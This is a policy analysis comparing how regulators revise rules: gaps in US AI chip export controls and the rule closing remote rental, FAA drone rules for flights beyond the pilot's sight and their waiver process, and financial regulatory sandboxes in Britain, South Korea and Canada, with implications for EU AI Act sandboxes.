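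The H20 was weak for training but had faster memory than Nvidia's flagship H100, and memory speed often determines how quickly a model can answer requests. Like the EU's compute threshold, the chip rule measured what mattered most for training but missed much of what mattered for inference. BIS closed this gap after about 17 months, in April 2025, when it required a licence for the H20, citing the chip's memory and connections. In the last quarter before the gap closed, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, which suggests buyers were stockpiling.

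### A worldwide rule that never applied

By then BIS had issued a broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through third countries. It would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Close allies would have had few limits, countries under US arms embargoes would have stayed largely shut out, and most other countries would have faced caps on how many chips they could buy. Exporters had until 15 May to comply.

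Two days before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and American allies. BIS promised a replacement but didn't formally remove the old text until November 2026. For those 18 months, companies had to work out which parts of the unenforced rule still mattered, because some restated older guidance that BIS might still apply.

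### Reversals on sales to China

The US government changed its policy on H20 exports to China within about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from those sales. Nvidia had by then written off $4.5 billion because of the April restriction. The Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the chips, and few sales followed.

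President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell its much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers in exchange for a 25% fee to the government, JD Supra reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into effect 38 days later. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the H200, more than three times the original limit and nearly seven times the H20's score.

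The technical argument for the change was that a fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the best chips as they improve. Nvidia's newer B200, at about 36,000, has more than twice the H200's processing power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, argued that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology", as quoted in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). But the figures look fitted to particular products. By Introl's calculation, AMD's MI325X scores 20,800, just under the new limit. Changes in technology don't explain the fee either, and *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* attributes the decision to Nvidia's lobbying.

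BIS had learned from the A800 and the H20, and its new rule is looser than the previous one but better designed. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so a designer can't create another chip to fit under the performance limit. Total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of those to American customers, and an independent American laboratory must confirm each shipment's performance.

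The effect on actual sales was slow and small. Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026, and the records list them as not shipped, according to EconoTimes. Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then China had become the main obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries in August, when the Chinese government was approving imports one at a time and companies had to keep most of the chips the United States had allowed them to buy outside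 the mainland.

Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Those sales were about 2% of the $115.8 billion in revenue it reported for that quarter. Its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales.

### Renting chips abroad: a gap of four years

Throughout these changes, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could rent time on one in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. The export rules covered the movement of chips, and renting a chip in another country doesn't require moving it. BIS asked for comments on the problem in October 2023, and the House of Representatives passed a bill about it in September 2024, but the bill did not become law.

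In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, four days after its release. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres that already provide such power have 90 days to obtain one. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies in those countries are exempt if exporters report the transactions.

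Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for significant computing power at a combined TPP of 12 million, which is about 757 H200 chips at 15,832 each. DeepSeek's V3 cluster had 2,048 H800s, each with about the same processing power as an H200, so it would be at 2.7 times the limit. The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres that work as one. The law firm already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing they provide to Chinese customers, which may open the next gap in the rules.

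| Gap | Open | Length | Known sales or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower connections (A800, H800) | October 2022 to October 2023 | 12 months | About 100,000 A800s ordered for 2023 |
| Chips with fast memory but little processing power (H20) | November 2023 to April 2025 | 17 months | $4.6 billion in the last quarter |
| Renting chips abroad | October 2022 to November 2026 | 49 months | No official total |

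Nobody has a reliable figure for the rentals. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports two estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The first is that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule, which gives some idea of the demand. The second is that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China itself. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, that is about a million chips, more than BIS had approved for sale by May. The estimate is uncertain, but if it is roughly right, the controls were much less strict in practice than on paper, and rewriting the thresholds would not have fixed that.

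Most of the longest gap was time spent deciding, not time required by procedure. Export controls are exempt from the usual American requirements to publish a proposal, invite comments and delay the effective date, so BIS could have acted within days at any time in those four years. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) connects the timing to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the week before, which had heightened concern about Chinese access to the company's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) names the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than BIS, as the bodies that wrote and directed the rule.

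Companies may comment until 19 January 2027, two months after the rule took effect. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the rule's statements about past rentals contestable, because they bear on whether data centres broke the law before the rule existed. Consulting companies first might have settled that question, but it would have given Chinese customers time to rent or buy as much as they could.

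As of December 2026, BIS reviews exports of H200-class chips to China case by case, presumes refusal for stronger chips and requires licences for large rentals. Any of these rules could change within weeks. The same exemption let BIS close the rental gap in four days and open the Chinese market to the H200 without consulting anyone. If buyers and their government expect a reversal, the buyers have reason to stockpile chips while sales are legal and the government has reason to build its own chip industry. James reports that Chinese-made chips had already taken over much of the market by the time the first H200s arrived.

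## Drones in the United States: strict flight rules and a decade of exemptions

American agencies can also take many years to change a strict rule. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires the pilot of a small commercial drone to keep it in sight. This requirement dates from June 2016, when the agency introduced a set of rules called Part 107, and still applied in early December 2026. Meanwhile, the agency has exempted more than a thousand operators case by case.

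The requirement exists mainly to prevent collisions. Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft. The pilot must know the drone's position, altitude and direction and watch the sky around it for other traffic, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The FAA can waive the requirement if an operator shows that a flight would be safe without it.

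Pilots must keep their drones in sight, which rules out most deliveries and long inspections because a small drone is hard to see beyond a kilometre or so. One American power company has 29,000 miles of transmission lines to inspect, according to NBAA's *Long-Awaited Proposed BVLOS Drone Rule Published*. (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight".) Operators can post observers along a route, but paying them removes much of the saving. After Hurricane Helene cut off towns in North Carolina in 2024, drones helped responders find dangerous roads, but the rule limited longer flights along flooded highways and deliveries to isolated communities, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

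Delivery companies also need an air carrier certificate to carry other people's goods beyond the operator's sight. The rules for that certificate were written for crewed aircraft, and GAO reported in 2023 that companies had to request exemptions from requirements such as carrying the flight manuals on board. By September 2022 the FAA had received 48 requests for certificates, and only four companies had one.

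### Ten years without a replacement

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| June 2016 | The FAA issues Part 107 |
| January 2021 | The FAA allows flights at night and over people without a waiver, under certain conditions |
| March 2022 | An advisory committee recommends rules for flights out of sight |
| September 2024 | The FAA misses Congress's deadline for a proposal |
| 7 August 2025 | The FAA publishes its proposal, Part 108 |
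| 28 January 2026 | The FAA reopens public comments for two weeks |
| 1 February 2026 | The FAA misses President Trump's deadline for a final rule |
| 10 July 2026 | The FAA sends the final rule to the White House for review |
| 7 December 2026 | Congress's deadline for the final rule |

Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House was still reviewing the text.

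The longest delay was the 41 months between the committee's report and the proposal. A change of government partly caused it. A draft reached the White House in late 2024, but officials had not published it when President Biden left office, and it went back to the FAA, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Robbins (2025), testifying to Congress for the drone industry association AUVSI, counted 261 days since the missed deadline.

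Unlike the deadline that hurried the EU's first amendment to the AI Act, these deadlines seem to have done little to speed up the work, because the FAA faced no consequences for missing them.

Part 108 would let approved companies routinely fly drones beyond the operator's sight, at or below 400 feet, without requesting a waiver. Smaller, lower-risk operations would need a permit, and riskier ones a certificate. Safety requirements would depend partly on how many people live under the route. Companies would be responsible for training their staff. The trade site DroneXL gives a weight limit of 1,320 pounds, compared with 55 pounds under Part 107.

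The proposal would also tighten the rules for some operators. DroneXL reports that the proposal would end waivers for flying out of sight under Part 107. Pilot Institute, which submitted a comment on the proposal, warned that the change could ground small businesses that have flown safely by hand for years and cannot afford highly automated drones. Critics also object to a condition that would exclude drones from countries without a suitable agreement with the United States, including drones made by the Chinese manufacturer DJI.

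### How waivers became faster

At first the FAA refused most requests. The Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, reported in *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018) that the FAA had turned down 73% of requests for operations such as flying out of sight or over people. GAO found that the FAA received 17,098 requests under Part 107 between fiscal years 2019 and 2021, approved about 20% and denied about 63%. Applicants withdrew or cancelled most of the rest.

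FAA officials said most of the rejected applications were incomplete. But nine of the 15 industry representatives GAO interviewed said the agency had not made clear what it required. Applicants had to propose their own safety measures and wait to learn whether officials would accept them. One FAA office told a company to expect approval, and another later told it the opposite.

As a remedy, the advisory committee had suggested in 2022 that the FAA publish standard scenarios, each describing a common type of flight and the precautions that would make it acceptable. Officials replied that the law limited how far they could standardise exceptions. In 2023, however, the FAA issued a template for emergency services that send drones ahead of their crews. According to DroneXL (2023), this cut the approval time from more than six months to a few days. The agency had sped up approvals for one group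 by settling the acceptable conditions in advance, without changing the general rule.

DroneXL (2026) reports that the FAA granted 976 waivers for such emergency programmes in the seven years to April 2025. Over the next ten months, more than 1,000 public safety agencies obtained one, over eight times the earlier monthly rate.

Companies waited longer for access on this scale. A later audit by the Inspector General, summarised in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain* (McNabb, 2025), found that by October 2024 the FAA had issued 190 waivers for flying out of sight under Part 107 to 134 operators, including universities and energy companies. The FAA had also cut the average time for an air carrier certificate from two and a half years to between six and eight months. AUVSI counted 809 Part 107 waivers of all kinds in 2024, up 256% in a year, according to Inside Unmanned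 Systems' *FAA Data Confirms What the Drone Industry Already Knows*. The association treats the growth as evidence of a bottleneck, but it could equally mean the bottleneck was easing.

The FAA has since added a waiver route under Section 927 of a 2024 law. According to Hogan Lovells, applicants do not have to show a public benefit or go through public comment. In June 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to start using AI tools to speed up its reviews, according to Autonomy Global's *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*.

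Case-by-case exemptions let the FAA loosen a strict rule where it has examined the risk and keep the rule elsewhere. But they favour applicants who can afford to prepare a safety case, and they work only if officials check that operators keep to the conditions. In 2018 the Inspector General found that the FAA had inspected few operators, and warned that slow reviews might lead more people to fly without permission.

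### What the pilot programmes taught the FAA

Every approved flight could also have supplied evidence for a better general rule. The FAA created two programmes partly to gather such evidence, which makes them similar to regulatory sandboxes.

The Integration Pilot Program ran from 2017 to October 2020. Nine state, local and tribal governments and their industry partners made more than 21,000 flights under it. The FAA published the final report 14 months after the program ended, and the committee drafting recommendations for flights beyond the operator's sight said it never had access to the report. DOT Office of Inspector General (2022) concluded that the results fell short of what industry and participants had expected.

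Eight of the nine governments joined the successor programme, BEYOND. By the end of its first phase in 2024, participants had made 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond the pilot's sight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data*. The auditors examined about 44,000 of the flights out of sight and found that operators had made fewer than 763, or about 2%, without a visual observer. Because someone was watching the drone on nearly all of these flights, they revealed little about how safely a drone could operate when nobody was watching. Two participants made 95% of the flights out of sight, according to McNabb.

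Even the 2% figure is uncertain, because FAA records showed one operator flying with observers when the operator said it had flown without them. GAO found that FAA staff could not search the field that noted which waiver applications might need a full safety assessment, so they could not easily identify the complex operations they could learn most from.

The US Department of Transportation announced a second phase of the FAA's BEYOND programme in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Major Expansion of FAA BEYOND* (2026), and credited the first phase with informing the coming rule. But the Inspector General had found in 2025 that the FAA was not using comprehensive programme data in its rulemaking. The team writing the rule had also decided that it no longer needed figures on social and economic benefits, although collecting them was one of BEYOND's goals.

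Experience did have some influence on the rules. FAA officials told GAO that earlier waivers were the basis for the 2021 rule on flights over people, though they could not document which lessons they had used. The Part 108 proposal also draws on drone flights in North Texas, where several companies have shared the same airspace since July 2024. The FAA concluded from those flights that industry can manage much of its own drone traffic.

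BEYOND's second phase will add as many as eight governments and study flights at airports, in controlled airspace and across borders, according to *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026). The department announced this phase seven weeks after the FAA sent the final Part 108 rule to the White House, so the results will come too late for the rule's first version but could help with later revisions.

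### Who should give way

The delay since August 2025 is easier to justify than the earlier ones. If no pilot is watching the sky around a drone, something else has to prevent collisions. Many aircraft use a system called ADS-B to broadcast their GPS position at least once a second, and a drone can receive the signal and move away. But gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters do not have to carry a transmitter, and some military and police aircraft may fly with theirs switched off.

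The FAA proposed to reverse the existing priority by giving drones under Part 108 "presumptive right-of-way" over crewed aircraft (*Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, FAA, 2026). Crewed aircraft would keep priority if they were broadcasting their position, using an airport or heliport, or flying in the busiest controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed this change.

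| Solution | Who bears the burden | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Silent aircraft give way to drones | Pilots without transmitters | A small drone is hard to see from a cockpit |
| All low-flying aircraft broadcast | Owners of crewed aircraft | Cost and privacy; some aircraft have no electrical system |
| Drones detect silent aircraft | Drone operators | Cameras confuse aircraft with birds, microphones pick up wind, and some radars have a short range |

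The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) warned that many of the rule's provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". The FAA's advisory committee had wanted crewed aircraft without transmitters to yield to drones. The FAA told GAO it doubted such aircraft could give way, but it still proposed a version of the idea, with exceptions.

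A related flaw, according to CSIS, is that the proposal would require drones to detect silent aircraft only in the busiest controlled airspace and over the densest populations. The number of people below a drone indicates how much harm it could do if it fell, but is a poor guide to the chance of hitting another aircraft. Crop dusters work over fields where almost nobody lives, so their pilots would get the least protection.

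Cheap portable transmitters might satisfy both sides. But in January 2026 the FAA was still asking the public whether suitable devices existed, who made them and how soon they could reach the American market. It had tested prototypes in 2024 and had already written standards for a simpler beacon, which no manufacturer had produced. The committee had raised the question of right of way nearly four years before the FAA reopened the comment period. The safety conflict is real, and a rushed decision could have led to deaths, but that does not explain why the agency took so long to ask the public about it.

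### Europe and Rwanda

The EU and Rwanda also restrict drone flights beyond the operator's sight, but years ago both gave operators a regular way to get permission. In GAO's 2023 report, nine of 15 industry representatives said other countries were further along with drone rules, while FAA officials believed the United States was ahead.

The EU's common drone rules have applied since 31 December 2020 and divide flights into three categories by risk. In the "open" category, anyone who meets the basic conditions can fly a drone of less than 25 kilograms without authorisation, but must keep it in sight and normally below 120 metres. Most flights out of sight fall into the "specific" category, where the operator assesses the risk by a published method and the national aviation authority decides whether to authorise the flight. The "certified" category covers the most dangerous uses, such as carrying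 passengers, and its rules are much like those for conventional aircraft.

European operators don't need an individual authorisation if their flight fits a standard scenario. Since January 2024, one scenario has allowed flights beyond the pilot's sight over a controlled area in a sparsely populated region, up to one kilometre from the pilot, or two kilometres with observers. The FAA's advisory committee recommended this kind of tool. Long delivery routes exceed these limits, so they still need an individual authorisation, and waiting times can differ between countries.

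The published method assesses the danger to people on the ground separately from the danger of a collision in the air, so it also avoids the flaw that CSIS found in Part 108. The EU's aviation safety agency can update the method without new legislation. The EU therefore keeps a strict default and makes the conditions for exceptions easier to revise.

Rwanda moved earlier and went further than the United States in allowing drone delivery. The American company Zipline began delivering blood to Rwandan hospitals by drone in October 2016, four months after the FAA issued Part 107. Its drones fly far beyond their operators' sight and drop packages by parachute. In January 2018, the Rwandan government adopted performance-based rules, which set the level of safety a mission must reach and let the operator show how it will reach it.

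Drones delivered blood products in about 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes faster than road delivery, and hospitals threw away less expired blood. Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues reported these results in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2022, after analysing 12,733 orders from 2017 to 2019.

But Rwanda had conditions that the United States lacks. It has little private flying, and its regulator could work closely with one company on known routes for a government customer. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* reports that Zipline had made more than a million deliveries on four continents by April 2024. That total includes flights under FAA waivers, so it reflects the company's experience under several regulators more than the merits of Rwanda's rules.

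Accident figures are also hard to compare. An American operator under Part 107 must report a crash that seriously injures someone or does more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. For the simplest flights, EU law requires a report only after a death, a serious injury or an incident involving a crewed aircraft. A minor crash could therefore appear in American records but not in European ones.

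### What the safety record can show

A ban on flying out of sight should reduce collisions by keeping most drones close to their pilots. It is much harder to show that the drones the FAA kept on the ground would have been dangerous.

The flights the agency allowed are a poor sample. It rejected most applications, so the successful operators were probably more careful than average, and nearly all the BEYOND flights had observers. There were also too few flights for even a perfect record to prove much. If none of n flights ends in a collision, the highest collision rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is about 3/n. For the 763 flights without observers, this is about one collision in 250 flights. For all 48,383 of BEYOND's flights out of sight, it is about one in 16,000. At that rate, a million flights could result in about 60 collisions.

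In two of the best-known collisions, the pilots broke the rule by flying their drones out of sight without permission. One drone hit an Army helicopter near New York in September 2017, and the other damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles in January 2025. These cases show that drones can endanger crewed aircraft, but they are weak evidence about the risk when a company has trained staff, an ADS-B receiver and an approved route.

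Such violations also make the American rule less strict in practice than on paper. The National Football League recorded more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, up from about a dozen in 2017, according to CSIS. Nobody knows the true number of near misses because radar often fails to record small drones and pilots struggle to identify them, as AVweb's *FAA Needs Better Drone-Safety Plans* explains.

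The harm from strict rules is easier to see, though some of it comes from slow revision. Emergency services waited more than six months for approvals that the FAA later granted in days, and the FAA did this without changing the general rule.

### Limits of the comparison with AI

As sensors and software improved, the rule that operators keep every drone in sight became stricter than safety required, whereas many AI rules become less protective as technology advances. Delay in revising the drone rule mainly deprived the public of useful flights, rather than exposing it to harm, as delay does in the ageing model. Some AI rules also become too strict over time, such as a fixed compute threshold that catches models no longer near the frontier.

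Drone exemptions are also easier to contain than AI exemptions would be. A waiver can limit a flight to a particular aircraft, area and operator, and the FAA can withdraw it if something goes wrong. No regulator could do the same for an AI model once people have copied its files. A drone crash usually harms people in one place and leaves wreckage to investigate, whereas an AI system's failure can spread across many organisations before anyone notices.

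Drones have also improved more slowly than AI. At METR's pace, the length of task that AI can complete would double nine or ten times in the 41 months between the committee's report and the Part 108 proposal. Drones do change, and one industry representative complained to GAO that certification takes three to five years, by which time the equipment can be outdated. But the main dangers of a commercial drone, falling on someone or hitting an aircraft, are still the ones the FAA considered in 2016.

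## Financial technology: regulatory sandboxes and China's online lending boom

Financial regulators have run supervised trials similar to the FAA's drone programmes, but on a much larger scale. In 2015 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced the first regulatory sandbox, in which firms test products on real customers. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

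Supporters hope sandboxes will help new firms enter the market and teach regulators how to revise their rules. Economists have studied the first effect closely, but there is much less evidence on the second. During China's online lending boom, thousands of lenders opened without being screened through a sandbox and with almost no supervision. By November 2020, none were left.

### How the British sandbox works

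Regulators usually write financial rules with a familiar kind of business in mind. A start-up whose app gives investment advice without a human adviser may not know which rules apply to it, and full authorisation is expensive for a product that might fail. A regulatory sandbox lets the start-up try the product on a small scale first. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out the steps.

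| Step | What happens | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| First check | FCA staff decide whether the firm is eligible; it cannot appeal | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Full assessment | A panel of senior officials accepts or rejects the firm | 8 to 12 weeks |
| Preparation | The firm and its case officer work out the test, the safeguards and the legal tools | About 4 weeks |
| Restricted authorisation, if the product needs it | The firm gets permission to do only what the test requires | Varies |
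| Test | The firm offers the product to a limited number of customers | About 6 months |
| Exit | The firm reports its results and can apply to have the restrictions lifted | Within 3 months |

The whole process takes just over a year, not counting the wait for authorisation. At the pace METR reports, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about three times in that period.

The FCA relaxes fewer rules than the word "sandbox" suggests. According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox*, a participant still needs authorisation for any activity that normally requires it. The regulator can waive or modify one of its own rules for the test if the rule is too difficult to meet, but it cannot waive national or international law. It can also explain how it would interpret a rule in the firm's case. If neither is possible, it can promise in a letter not to discipline the firm during the test, although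 the firm remains liable to its customers. Much of the protection comes from keeping the test short and the number of customers small.

The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* require applicants to offer something genuinely new that benefits consumers and to need the FCA's help. A large compliance team counts against a firm. *Information on number of sandbox applications received from 2021-2025* (2026) shows that the FCA has become much more selective. It accepted 24 of 69 applicants to the first round in 2016, but only 14 of 142 in the year to March 2026. The FCA's *Theme 4* reports that 59% of the rejected applications did not show a need for support and 58% were not innovative enough. The FCA suggests that some ideas have become ordinary.

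### What firms gained

Firms chose to apply to the sandbox and the FCA chose which to admit, so a simple comparison with other start-ups would mix up the effect of the sandbox with whatever made these firms promising. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024) avoided part of this problem by comparing firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. They could do this because the FCA admitted five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. After entry, firms raised 15% more capital, and their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents.

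*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a 2020 draft by Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, uses a main sample of 56 firms. On average, a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising money in any quarter, and entering a sandbox added 3.1 percentage points. The amount raised went up immediately, peaked in the third quarter after entry and returned to normal after about two years. A second comparison, with similar firms that never entered, gave almost the same result.

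The economists think admission to the sandbox signals quality, since investors responded immediately and the gains were largest for small, young firms that outsiders find hard to judge. Help from the FCA's case officers also seems to matter, because firms whose chief executives had a background in law gained less.

The 15% figure is less certain than it looks. In about 94% of the draft's observations, a firm raised nothing that quarter. Because zero has no logarithm, the economists added one to every amount before taking logarithms. Jiafeng Chen and Jonathan Roth showed in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2024 that percentages calculated this way can depend on the unit, such as dollars or thousands of dollars. The draft reports similar results from a method better suited to zeros, but the finding that firms had a higher chance of raising money is probably more reliable.

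Hellmann and colleagues are more doubtful that participants benefited. They matched sandbox firms with other fast-growing start-ups of the same age and industry. The sandbox firms had more employees and were more likely to raise money than the matched firms. But they did no better after entry than before, which suggests that the FCA picked firms that were already stronger and that the sandbox did not improve them. In a 2024 version of the paper, the economists allowed the effect to differ between groups of entrants, and the average funding gain was no longer statistically significant.

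The economists did find benefits for firms outside the sandbox. When a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two and three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. Imitation could explain this. For example, one British crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could use online tutorials and quizzes to certify that they understood the risks, and later platforms could expect the regulator to accept the same method. However, the statistical evidence is thin. The economists examined two outcomes in each of four later quarters and found significant effects in only three of the eight cases, one of them only weakly significant.

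Both papers drew on the same small set of British firms, so more data from the same years would not settle the disagreement. Neither measured whether customers were better off. According to the 2020 draft, it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability.

### What regulators learned

A sandbox could shorten regulatory lag by helping officials notice new products early and by giving them evidence about how to change a rule. Funding data cannot show whether it does either. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, doubts that sandboxes teach regulators much about protecting the public. A firm that has designed its product to comply with existing law has no reason to apply, and neither does one that claims the law doesn't cover it. Regulators therefore get a skewed picture of the market, and the firms they learn least about may include the most dangerous.

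Allen, a law professor at American University, also worries about regulatory capture, in which officials come to put an industry's interests before the public's. An agency that has chosen a firm and coached it for months will want it to succeed, and may hear about the technology mainly from that firm. She also objects to the cost, citing a 2019 report by a United Nations adviser's office and a Cambridge research centre, in which almost two thirds of the regulators interviewed had badly underestimated the resources a sandbox needs. The same report found that officials could answer most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live test. An office that only advises innovators would be cheaper.

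Sandboxes have also had little success across borders. In 2020 an international network of financial regulators invited firms to test products in several countries at once. Each firm had to satisfy the entry criteria of every country it chose. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two led to live tests. Allen notes that the network has not run a second round. She adds that agencies wanting "their" firms to succeed may be reluctant to share what they learn with each other, which would matter for AI products sold worldwide.

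#### Rules that changed

South Korea has an unusually clear record of rule changes linked to a sandbox. Its Financial Services Commission (FSC) launched a sandbox in April 2019 that exempts firms from specific regulations for up to four years. By April 2021, according to the FSC's *Meaningful Improvements in Financial Services Made Possible by Financial Regulatory Sandbox* (2021), it had identified 68 regulations to improve, changed 14 of them and begun preparing changes to 22 more. Just over half had therefore been changed or were being revised within two years. The first changes the FSC lists include simpler rules for renewing insurance and a revised credit information law that split a single category of credit bureau into three.

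Korea then let firms request rule changes themselves. Under a law that the government approved in April 2021, a participant can ask the authorities to change the rule that blocks its service. If they agree, they can extend its exemption by up to 18 months while they make the change, according to the FSC's *Government Approves Revised Law to Support Innovative Financial Services* (2021). Without an extension, a service might have had to stop after four years because the law had not yet been changed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Extension of Financial Regulation Sandbox Special Period*. The FAA's drone waivers were not tied to changes in the general rule in this way.

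This is good evidence that a sandbox can speed up revision, though the FSC is reporting on its own programme and some of the changes might have happened anyway. The insurance revision came in October 2019, six months after the launch. Officials may have learned from the application alone that the old rule was an obstacle, before any test had produced much data. That would support Allen's view that the useful learning doesn't need a live test.

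Progress since then seems to have been uneven. Herald Business reports that the FSC has approved services 1,072 times since 2019. But the FSC's chairman, Lee Eog-weon, acknowledged in June 2026 that there had been limits in helping firms move from the sandbox into the ordinary financial system. Lee plans to review each service every year and promptly change the relevant laws when a service does well (Kim, 2026, *Lee Eog-weon*).

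The changes in Korea mostly removed obstacles, a likely result of the programme's design. Firms apply when a rule blocks them, so officials constantly hear from applicants about rules that are too strict, but not about rules that are too weak. A regulator can still use what it sees in a sandbox to tighten rules. After a sandbox on privacy, Colombia's data protection authority issued guidelines on AI in 2024 that call for stronger anonymisation and detailed records of system design. But a government that relied on sandboxes for most of its evidence would probably revise its rules mainly by loosening them.

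The FCA now invites groups of firms to test the same kind of product while it is still writing the rules, which could reduce this bias. The first group works on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against an ordinary currency. The FCA's *Innovation Insights* says that such groups produce comparable evidence on how policy proposals work in practice. The final crypto rules will be a good test of this method if the FCA publishes which proposals it changed because of the trials and whether any became stricter.

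#### Crypto platforms in Canada

Canadian regulators also used a sandbox to tighten rules, but usually too late. Crypto trading platforms hold their customers' coins and cash, so a dishonest manager can steal them. QuadrigaCX, a Canadian platform, collapsed in early 2019 owing about 76,000 customers C$215 million. In March 2021, the regulators published joint guidance on how securities law applied to such platforms. The much larger exchange FTX failed in November 2022. In February 2023, the regulators told unregistered platforms to accept stricter conditions immediately or leave the country, according to the law firm Dentons.

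In *Sandbox Fictions*, Sarro (2025) credits the regulators with reducing the greatest danger, the theft or careless handling of customers' assets. But he found that even with platforms under their supervision, they tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after it had caused enough harm to draw public attention to their inaction.

Regulators responded to FTX in just over three months, which is fast for this field. They could enact changes quickly because they set conditions for each platform individually and did not need new legislation, but they still decided to make a change only after a scandal.

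Individual conditions were also hard to replace with general rules. Sarro counted 19 platforms that were still operating under such conditions in early 2025, long after formally leaving the sandbox. The terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation. In 2023 and 2024 the regulators tolerated stablecoin trading that, based on their statements, appeared to breach the terms. The CSA, the umbrella body for Canada's securities regulators, lists at least three amendments to the conditions for one early participant, an online platform for investing in start-ups. Regulators can change such conditions quickly, but other firms and the public can find it hard to tell what the rule is.

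### Sandboxes for AI

The EU AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or share one. A company in a sandbox follows a plan agreed with the national authority. If it follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot receive an administrative fine for breaking the Act during the test, but it remains liable for harm to other people. In May 2026 only one of the 27 member states had a sandbox running, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. It was probably Spain's, the only one that *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes* (Ruschemeier, 2025) mentions as already established.

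The Digital Omnibus has since moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin in December 2027, so a state that opens its sandbox at the deadline will give companies only four months of testing before they have to comply. A test as long as a typical British one would end after the duties had begun. Companies could still learn from it, but officials would get the results too late to improve the first version of the requirements.

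Evidence from the sandboxes also has to pass through several levels before it can change the Act. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* places companies at the bottom, where they produce evidence by testing their systems. National authorities and the AI Office collect and filter it, and only the Commission, at the top, can adapt the rules. The paper identifies a weakness at the bottom, where there is no common technical infrastructure for the tests. If two countries measure the accuracy of a recruitment tool differently, nobody can combine their results. The paper proposes standard test environments that measure properties such as accuracy, bias and resistance to attack, which companies could use inside or outside a regulatory sandbox.

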